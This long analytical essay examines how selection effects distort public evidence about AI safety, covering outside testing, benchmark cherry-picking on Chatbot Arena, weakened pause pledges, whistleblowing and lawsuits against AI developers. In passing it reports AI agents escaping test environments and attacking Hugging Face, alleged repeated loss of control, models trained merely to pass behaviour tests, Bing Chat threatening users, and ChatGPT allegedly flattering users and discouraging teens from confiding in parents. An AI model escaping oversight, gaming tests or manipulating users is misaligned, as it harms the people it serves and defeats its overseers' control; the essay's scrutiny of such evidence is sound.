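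Tests need to be more secure, but that may also make them less realistic, because a model that can't reach the internet can't show what it would do there. If companies respond to an embarrassing discovery by narrowing access, testers will report fewer incidents whether or not the models have improved. The discoveries did affect Anthropic's own assessment, though. In its Mythos 5.1 model report, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing its uncertainty after recent incidents in cyber evaluations.

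### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Even a tester with excellent access may publish only a verdict, which readers have to take on trust. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued against this in the September 2026 essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. The essay is about the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Many people want outside testers to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. For instance, a company may report good scores on a behaviour test when training has only taught the model to pass it. Cotra wants much more concrete evidence, with outside investigators forming hypotheses, testing them as scientists do, and publishing as much of the underlying data as they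 can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves.

Cotra expects three groups to benefit. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now struggle to do because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company staff from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could judge the testers, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. This last benefit bears most directly on selection effects, because if companies choose their testers and testers publish only conclusions, nobody outside can tell whether the companies have chosen lenient ones.

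Commercial secrecy is the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic said it redacted METR's October assessment because the material could help rivals. This reason conflicts directly with the first of Cotra's benefits, since a report detailed enough for a competitor to copy a safety method may also reveal how the company trains its models. Concern about helping rivals can also be unselfish, because someone who thinks AI development is already too fast has reason to worry about publishing anything that accelerates it.

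METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Outsiders can argue about what this estimate implies, as Mowshowitz does in citing it to dispute Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its risk thresholds. But they can do little to check the estimate itself, because most of the best evidence was redacted.

Security is a better reason for secrecy in some cases. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help people who want to do the same. The White House gave a related reason for reviewing models first, saying it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Security concerns can justify delaying publication or giving governments a private version, but they do not seem to justify withholding facts such as how many tests a company ran or how often a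 safeguard failed.

Cotra accepts some of these limits. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident came with an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code, and Cotra expects that testers will always have to negotiate some redactions. Cotra writes less about companies that would rather refuse access than see the evidence published. A tester that insists on full publication may produce better reports on willing companies and none on the rest. Testers could partly remedy this by publishing the terms of every agreement, including what the company could remove, so that readers can tell how much to discount the result.

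### Testing without permission

Researchers can download an open model without an invitation, so its developer can't choose which version they test, limit their testing time or block their report. Outside testers therefore know a good deal about Chinese models whose developers seldom answer surveys. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

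AISI also measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2026 it found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If AISI never received the strongest closed model, its estimate makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI warned that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by closed ones.

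Closed models are harder to test without permission. Anyone can pay to use a product such as Fable 5.1, so AISI could have studied that version as a customer after launch. But customers get the model with its safeguards and usually can't see its full reasoning. The company can also update the model halfway through a study or suspend an account that sends suspicious requests. Safety research often looks suspicious because researchers have to make dangerous requests to test whether a model will help with them.

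Usage terms may forbid outside testing outright. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that the threat of suspension or legal action discourages honest researchers from testing models and publishing what they find. They proposed that developers commit to a legal and a technical "safe harbor". Under the legal one, developers would promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws responsibly. The technical one would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, for instance by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them. Companies already run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues considered these a poor substitute because the company chooses who gets in.

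Companies reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Independent vetting would help, but it would bring back some selection, because well-connected universities would get approval more easily than unknown individuals. A developer's promise of legal protection also can't bind anyone else. The code-hosting site GitHub confirmed that the agents' behaviour in AISI's tests broke its terms of service, and a private researcher whose agent did the same could face a complaint from GitHub or from the people affected. Legal protection would therefore help less with research on agents that act on the open internet than with tests that stay inside a closed environment or concern only what a model writes.

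## What companies publish about their own models and safety rules

A developer that keeps outside testers away can still publish its own test results. Most launch announcements include a table of scores, and many companies also post safety rules or sign public pledges. The company chooses which tests to report and when, and sometimes which of several attempts to report.

### How many releases come with a safety result

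SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The table is based on China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The figures in the two middle rows were calculated by subtraction.

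| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for that specific model, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Neither a matching result nor complete silence | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

These shares depend heavily on what counts as a release. Developers often publish a model in several sizes, then add compressed copies for cheaper hardware and versions specialised for code or images. One report could reasonably cover the whole family, and counting releases that way would make the record look much better, but probably still not good. If only one release in ten were different enough to need its own report, and all 31 results belonged to those 86 releases, the share with a result would rise from 3.6 to 36 percent, and the share with one by launch day to about 10 percent.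 For half to have a result, no more than 62 releases could have needed a report, or about seven per company in almost six years.

Some minor variants of a model need a new test. Further training can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even when the developer only wanted to improve its coding. A smaller copy, though, can usually do less harm than the original, so an old report on the larger model may be enough.

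Counting by release also gives the most weight to the companies that release the most models. A developer with 300 small variants affects the total far more than one with five major models, so the 3.6 percent figure is weak evidence about the typical company.

Companies could have privately tested the models in the 813 silent releases. Chinese rules also require developers of many public chatbots to assess the chatbots' security and file documents with the government before launch, so officials have probably seen results for some models that look untested from outside. As in Dye's model, the public can't tell a company with a bad result from one with no result.

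The count covers no Western developers, so it doesn't show that Chinese developers publish less than Western ones. The closest comparison comes from the 2025 Stanford index, which gives companies a point for testing a model's risks and publishing the results at launch. Four of 13 companies earned that point. The nine that didn't included Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Mistral. Stanford's 31 percent and SemiAnalysis's 1.1 percent aren't comparable, because the Stanford researchers looked at one flagship model per company and SemiAnalysis looked at every release.

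Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers publish results on ability benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests programming, while results on benchmarks for safety, fairness and similar qualities remain sparse. A general dislike of publishing can't explain the difference, because the comparison is within the same companies.

Companies publish ability scores more readily than safety scores partly because good ability scores help sell a model. Another reason may be that developers have settled on a few standard ability tests. If every rival reports a SWE-bench score, customers notice when one is missing and suspect it was poor, as the theory of unravelling predicts. Buyers expect to see few of the many competing safety benchmarks, so a company can leave one out without anyone noticing.

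A developer can also mislead customers without saying anything false, by publishing results only from the test conditions in which its model did well. On a safety benchmark called AILuminate, several frontier models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but according to Stanford HAI every model tested did worse when testers tried to get around its safeguards. On another test, models handled a false statement much less accurately when the user believed it than when someone else did. OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 98.2 to 64.4 percent accuracy, and DeepSeek's R1 from over 90 to 14.4 percent.

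### The best of many attempts

A company can also run the same test on many versions of a model and publish only the best score. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The press and the AI industry follow its ranking closely. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model should beat a model it leads by 100 points about 64 percent of the time.

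*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers had entered several private variants of a model under false names before a launch and then published a score for only one. Meta had 27 such variants in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images.

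The figure of 27 seems sound. The researchers collected about 5,800 contests and linked the anonymous models to developers using what the models wrote about their own identity. Models can be wrong about who made them, but Arena, which runs the ranking and knows the real number, did not include the 27 in its published list of errors in the paper. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* repeats the number, though its abstract attributes it to "one provider" without naming Meta. The researchers couldn't see the private scores, so they know that Meta tested 27 variants but not whether it released the one with the highest score.

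Picking the highest of 27 scores would raise the published result even if all 27 variants were equally good. Each variant faces different opponents, questions and voters, so its score will be above or below its true level. The standard deviation measures the typical size of that error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than two standard deviations too high. The chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 47 percent. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is almost exactly two standard deviations above the group's mean.

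To turn this into points on the ranking, start with a variant that has 1,000 votes and wins about half its contests. Chance moves its share of wins by about 1.6 percentage points either way. Near even odds, one point of score is worth about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard deviation is about 11 points. With 3,000 votes it falls to about six. The winner's average bonus from luck alone is then:

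| Variants tested | Standard deviations above average | Bonus with 1,000 votes each | Bonus with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from one variant to ten adds more than three times as much as going from ten to 27.

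Singh and colleagues checked the effect on the real site by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four models ranked between them. In a second trial, they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. They describe these two scores as the extremes, so the 38-point gap may be larger than usual.

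Arena replied that the scores of the two identical copies were within the normal margin of error, which is about 20 points either way. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because this variation is what lets a developer benefit from picking the best of several scores. If a company published only the score of 1,069, readers wouldn't know that an identical model had scored 17 points lower.

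Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. In the paper's simulation, private testing adds far more than luck could, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The first result would need a spread of about 65 points between variants, and the second only about 27. Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread instead of measuring it. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 in the table.

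The bonus also fades after a launch, because new votes don't depend on the luck that got the variant chosen. If a developer picks a winner after 1,000 votes and gains 22 points, about seven of those points remain at 3,000 total votes and about two at 10,000. Journalists and customers are most attentive in the first days, when the bonus is largest. Arena promised to mark such scores as "provisional" until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tests only ten avoids the label and can still get about three quarters of the bonus possible from testing 27, as Meta did.

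Arena also argued that a large gain has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. This is partly right, because variants differ and customers benefit if the company releases the best one. But the variant that does best with Arena's voters may not be the best at other work, and customers don't always get the version that earned the score. In April 2025, Meta reached second place with a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, but it offered a different version for download.

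In its first replies, on Twitter, Arena emphasised that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this left out the paper's most interesting point. If a company tests dozens of models and releases the winner, the published score is still the highest of dozens of scores. The unpublished scores would also have shown how well the company was doing at building useful models.

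The two sides disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. Arena says that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped the AI company Cohere test nine models in early 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from universities, and Cohere had made none before their experiment began. Both accounts could be true if the rules allowed private testing but smaller developers didn't know how much of it others were doing. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

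A ranking can also mislead when it drops models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64 percent had weights that anyone could download. A dropped model's score is based on contests with older models, so it becomes hard to compare with the scores of the models that replaced it.

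The same arithmetic applies to safety tests, where the company would prefer a low number. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10 percent of dangerous requests, and its developer runs a test with 100 requests. The standard deviation of the measured rate is three percentage points, so the best of 27 such runs would show a failure rate of about 4 percent. The Arena study doesn't show that developers report only their best safety runs. But a reader who sees one result usually doesn't know how many the company had, and a developer could make this clear by publishing the number of runs and their average.

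Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of private variants a developer can test at once, perhaps at three. A cap of three would still leave a bonus of 0.85 standard deviations. Publishing every score would remove the problem because anyone could then calculate the average.

### What companies explain after something goes wrong

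A launch gives a company a reason to publish test scores, but no similar occasion forces it to explain an accident. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft gave only a short explanation. In a blog post about the product's first week, it wrote that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot or provoke it into an unintended tone, and it soon limited their length. Users learned from this how to avoid the problem, but Casper and colleagues wanted a fuller report, which could have helped other developers avoid repeating it.

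The public learned that Bing Chat had threatened users only because those users posted screenshots. If an unreleased model had threatened an employee, Microsoft could have decided whether anyone outside the company heard about it. The public record therefore contains many failures of released products but few from inside the companies, where the most capable models are used first.

Databases of AI incidents have the same gap because they rely mostly on the news. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review each submission, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Stanford HAI notes that this database leans towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The OECD collects incidents automatically from news in several languages and counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The AI Incident Database's 55 percent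 rise could come from more accidents, more use of AI or more interest from journalists, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

Casper and colleagues use cases like Bing Chat to argue against the common view that governments should regulate AI only on strong evidence of harm. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science." Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object that companies produce or control much of it, so a government that waits for evidence lets the companies influence when it acts. If a danger shows up mainly in companies' internal tests, policymakers will neglect it for as long as the results go unpublished.

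Companies' choices about what to publish are only one source of bias, and the others would remain even if every developer published everything it knew. Researchers study what is easy to measure. They can easily test whether a model insults a group of people, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect and often survives training against the obvious kind. Many researchers have also received money from the industry.

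The risk of a rare disaster is also hard to judge from a short record. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that the successes led engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes in a row are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a shuttle with a 28 percent chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine flights about once in 20 attempts. A complete and honest record of an AI company's first few years could be just as uninformative about a rare catastrophe, and an incomplete record is even less informative.

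One objection is that missing evidence can't justify just any law, because a company's silence may conceal a serious danger, a trivial fault or nothing, and a burdensome rule based on a guess could do harm. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the Stanford index, and 16 co-authors argued that policies which commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues criticise that article sharply, partly because five of its 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. The two groups' positions are closer than this criticism suggests. Casper and colleagues mainly want rules that produce information, such as duties to document and report risks, and the other article also calls for incident reporting and a registry, although it doesn't specify what regulators should do about them.

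A gap in the evidence is a good reason to require a report, because the report fills the gap and is a relatively small burden if there turns out to be no danger. It is a much weaker reason to ban a type of model.

### Promises made in Seoul and at the White House

Companies also publish promises about what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework was to define what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

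In 2025, METR listed 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 are among the 20 signatories:

| Signatories | Companies |
|---|---|
| With a framework on METR's 2025 list | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Not on the list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

Mistral still had no framework when the AI Safety Index appeared in the summer of 2026. Some of the others may no longer see themselves as frontier developers. Inflection, for example, lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in early 2024, two months before it signed.

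A researcher who studies the published frameworks covers only 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. If all 12 had a plan for addressing biological weapons risks, the share among signatories could be anywhere from 60 to 100 percent. It could be lower among developers in general, because many, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, never signed. DeepSeek and Alibaba did join separate safety commitments that a Chinese industry alliance published in December 2024, so counting only the Seoul signatories makes Chinese companies look less involved than they are.

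California and the European Union now require large developers to have a safety framework, so a company that publishes its first one in 2026 may only be obeying the law. A framework published in 2023 or 2024 was better evidence that the company wanted one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) examined whether sixteen companies had kept eight older commitments to the Biden administration. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it promised. A company got no credit on points where it had disclosed nothing.

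The companies scored a little over half on average, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

A zero here means that the company published nothing the researchers could credit. It doesn't show that the 11 large companies leave their models unprotected. Most of them have strong commercial reasons to guard the weights, and security reasons not to disclose how. The researchers' rule makes each score a minimum. A company may have kept more of its promises than its score shows, but it can't have kept fewer unless its public statements are false.

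A rule that treats silence as failure makes the industry look worse, whereas a survey that leaves out companies that don't reply usually makes it look better. The rule can still be reasonable for a public pledge, because a company that wants credit for a promise can fairly be asked to show that it kept it. But the average of just over half measures how much companies have proved in public, so a newspaper that reported it as the share of promises kept would overstate the failure.

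The study also covers only companies that signed the White House commitments, so a company can avoid a low score by not signing. xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers never signed, so they have no scores.

### Weakened promises to pause

A
 commitment to stop development is the most demanding promise a developer can make. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment to consider delaying development if it was both leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors kept going.

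Other developers had already made their promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the decision publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that following its own framework might depend on others adopting similar rules.

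Axios covered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index under a headline about companies retreating from their safety pledges. It cautioned that several of the reviewers, like the institute, are seriously worried about advanced AI. They include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was warning a UN conference about AI that same week, and David Krueger, a co-author of the paper on evidence-based policy that discusses Bing Chat. People who agree to grade AI companies for such an institute are probably more worried than the average expert, so their grades for the new policies may be harsh. But anyone can check what changed, without relying on the grades, by comparing the old and new versions of a framework.

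Companies have a serious reason not to pause alone. If one careful developer stops and four others continue, less careful people may build the same dangerous technology a few months later. A pause by one company could still help by giving governments a clear warning or making it harder for rivals to claim that their own models are safe. But the company would lose a great deal, and nobody can be sure that its pause would slow anyone else.

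But the same reason was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. By 2026, competition had become fiercer and pressure from investors and customers had grown. A promise that a company drops when it becomes hard to keep was never strong evidence of what the company would do. Outsiders therefore have reason to discount the conditional promises that replaced it too, especially since the developer itself judges whether the conditions apply.

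Anthropic's promise was less demanding in 2026 than in 2023, but outsiders had much more evidence about what the company was doing. Along with the new policy, Anthropic began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to let outside reviewers examine them. METR's reviews, including the one with much of its evidence redacted, came out of this arrangement.

Counting weakened promises is a poor way to compare developers, because only a company that published a promise can be seen to weaken it. Suppose five of nine developers promise to pause and three of them later soften the wording. The count would include three of the five that promised and none of the four that didn't, so the group that promised nothing would look more consistent. The same problem affects comparisons on military use of AI, which the institute's report also highlights. According to Axios, the report notes that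 some companies once broadly prohibited such use, but a developer that never had a ban can sell to an army without appearing to change its position.

If critics punish companies more for weakening a promise than for never making one, a cautious legal department will advise vague wording or no promise at all. Readers can reduce this incentive by comparing what each company promises now and marking down those that promise nothing. By that standard, Anthropic's weaker policy still rates above Mistral's lack of one, even though Anthropic broke a pledge.

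## Leaks, lawsuits and official investigations

Leaks, lawsuits and official investigations can reveal what scorecards, tests and company reports leave out. A company decides what goes into its safety framework, but it can't always stop a former employee from talking to a journalist or a court from demanding its emails. Evidence from these sources also has gaps, because someone has to be willing to talk, sue or investigate, and that happens far more often at some companies than at others.

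### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so the earlier lack of complaints about it meant very little. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth, which few people can afford to risk.

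OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise. That July, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its own severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute.

The institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation case at OpenAI between summer 2025 and summer 2026. It does mention an executive who opposed a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT. OpenAI fired the executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, and outsiders can't tell whether the firing was connected to that opposition.

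Companies have also become somewhat more open about how staff can raise concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies with a full whistleblowing policy in public. Anthropic has since become the second company in the index to publish one. In summer 2026, the institute scored nine companies on 29 features of a good policy, from zero to ten, using public documents and survey answers:

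| Company | Overall score | Confidentiality agreements can't block safety reports | Protects staff who go to the media as a last resort | Protects staff who report deceived testers or suppressed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 0.5 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
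| DeepSeek, Z.ai | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A score of zero can mean that the institute found no information. Google DeepMind scored well largely because of its survey answers. Z.ai answered the survey but skipped the questions on whistleblowing.

None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking how many reports staff make and what happens to them. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, so large companies can evidently do this.

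### Who can speak

An employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may be unable to speak out even after leaving. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir about the company. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling under which she may not promote the book or disparage Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The publisher had not signed such an agreement, and the book became a bestseller. A former engineer who knows about one skipped safety test is unlikely to have a publisher, and would take the same risk to tell a much smaller story.

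Staff at Chinese companies sometimes speak out. In 2021, an Alibaba employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexually assaulting her, after the company had ignored her complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but it later dismissed her too, along with ten employees who had spread the story internally. Colleagues who saw this had good reason to keep other problems to themselves. California's AI law now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it does little for staff in China or France.

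Facts that many employees know are also more likely to leak. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained internal documents about "Project Skippy", in which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok model. If everyone who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, a secret known to 200 people has an 87 percent chance of leaking. A secret known to three people has a 3 percent chance, and probably less in practice, because the company could easily work out who had talked. The details of a failed safety test may well be known only to a small team.

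Larger companies have more people who might talk. The institute lists three recent disputes between Google and its staff, and Google's parent company has roughly 190,000 employees. If those three disputes are one year's total, a company of 1,000 people would have one about every 60 years at the same rate. A small developer would therefore probably have a clean record even if it treated its staff no better than Google does.

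Such disputes often have little to do with AI safety. In one of the three, a senior sales employee in Britain said that Google had retaliated against her for reporting a manager's misconduct. The judge dismissed all her claims. Anyone who counts media reports of whistleblowing would include the case unless they checked how it ended.

### How court documents become public

American lawsuits can produce a lot of evidence because each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath. French and Chinese courts give the parties much less power to do this. Mistral or DeepSeek could therefore face as many lawsuits at home as OpenAI does in America and disclose far fewer internal documents.

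Most of what lawyers collect in a lawsuit never reaches the public. The complaint that opens a case is usually public, but it gives only one side's account. Emails and sworn interviews normally become public only if a lawyer attaches them to a court filing or uses them at trial, and even then a judge may seal the parts that contain trade secrets. Lawyers also choose exhibits that help their case. If a company hands over a million emails, readers may see only the 20 most embarrassing and a few that support its defence.

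Settlements, by contrast, can keep evidence private. A company with damaging documents has more reason to pay before anyone shows them in court, so the worst evidence may be the least likely to come out. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state. Any evidence that the lawyers had not yet presented may now stay private. Companies can also keep disputes out of open court with contracts that require private arbitration, as in the Wynn-Williams case.

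Even a company's statements to a court need checking. As late as May 2025, xAI described itself in its case against OpenAI as a Nevada benefit corporation, which has a legal duty to consider the public good as well as profit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status while the two companies were in dispute.

### What California's investigation of OpenAI revealed

OpenAI agents escaped from testing in July 2026, and their targets included Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for information. California sued on November 16.

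In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

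These claims are better evidence than most allegations because they concern what OpenAI told the office directly. The office has less direct knowledge of other matters, such as whether OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. But the office is trying to win a case, and "lost control" could mean anything from a brief unauthorised connection to an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The number of tests also matters, because losing control 80 times in 1,000 tests would be far more alarming than 80 in ten million.

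The figure became public because a state investigated OpenAI after a very public accident. Other developers may have had more such incidents or fewer, but without comparable figures from them, readers can't conclude that OpenAI is worse.

### The suits by eight states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia separately sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states all argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes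 discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it.

The states want penalties, damages and court orders to make ChatGPT safer. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models follow human values.

All of these are allegations, and no court has decided whether they are true. A judge's refusal to dismiss a case at an early stage doesn't settle the facts, because the judge generally assumes at that point that the allegations are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. A settlement usually contains no admission of wrongdoing. To know whether the allegations held up in court, readers would need a verdict or a judge's findings after hearing evidence from both sides.

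OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) also reports the company's figure that teenage users spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average doesn't rule out the harm the states describe. If 99 percent of teenage users spent ten minutes a day on it and 1 percent spent eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. OpenAI could help by publishing how many teenagers use ChatGPT for several hours a day.

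Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to Fortune (2026). In September, the state asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply before the trial. Such a request can make evidence public early, because the state has to support it. Texas sued in October, and by mid-November at least 11 states, including California, had sued OpenAI.

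The number of suits partly reflects how many people use ChatGPT. The eight states put its share of the American chatbot market at nearly half. A rival that was just as dangerous per user but had 5 percent of the market would harm about a tenth as many people. It would probably attract less than a tenth of the lawsuits, because a state with limited staff has more reason to sue the best-known company.

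### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also sent demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14. Curi (2026), citing an unnamed source, reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that the agency had subpoenaed both companies, but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

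Investigators who have both a company's marketing material and its incident records can check whether it told customers that a model was safe while its staff were recording problems. Outside researchers almost never have both kinds of document.

On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not identify them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The public can therefore connect only Anthropic with these demands, although other companies are involved. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny. A developer that isn't selling shares to the public doesn't have to publish such a warning.

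The public may see very little of what the FTC collects. Federal law generally requires the agency to keep this material confidential and exempts it from freedom of information requests. If the FTC sues, some of the evidence will appear in court filings. If it settles, it normally publishes a complaint and an order, which describe the alleged violations but include few of the underlying documents. If it drops the case, it may publish nothing more. A company can formally ask the FTC to cancel or narrow a demand for information, but that request usually becomes public, which gives companies a reason to negotiate privately.

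An investigation that ends without charges is weak evidence of good conduct. The FTC, for example, looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a company could test its models carelessly without breaking consumer protection law.

### Ten scandals or none

Suppose the press reports ten scandals at one developer in a year and none at another. The second may behave better, but its staff may also be less willing to talk, or journalists may pay it less attention. Here is how each explanation could produce the same record:

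| | Serious problems a year | Chance that an insider talks | Chance that the press then reports it | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 20 | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Second, if it behaves better | 0.8 | 50% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Second, if its staff are quieter | 20 | 2% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Second, if the press pays less attention | 20 | 50% | 4% | 0.4 |

In each of the last three rows, the second developer has about a two in three chance of having no reports during the year. It has 1/25 as many problems as the first developer in one of those rows and the same number in the other two.

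To compare two companies' conduct, a researcher needs evidence that doesn't depend on insiders or journalists. Outside testers could run the same tests on both companies' models, or a regulator could define what counts as an incident and demand records from both on that basis. Complaints per million users would help too, though they cover only released products.

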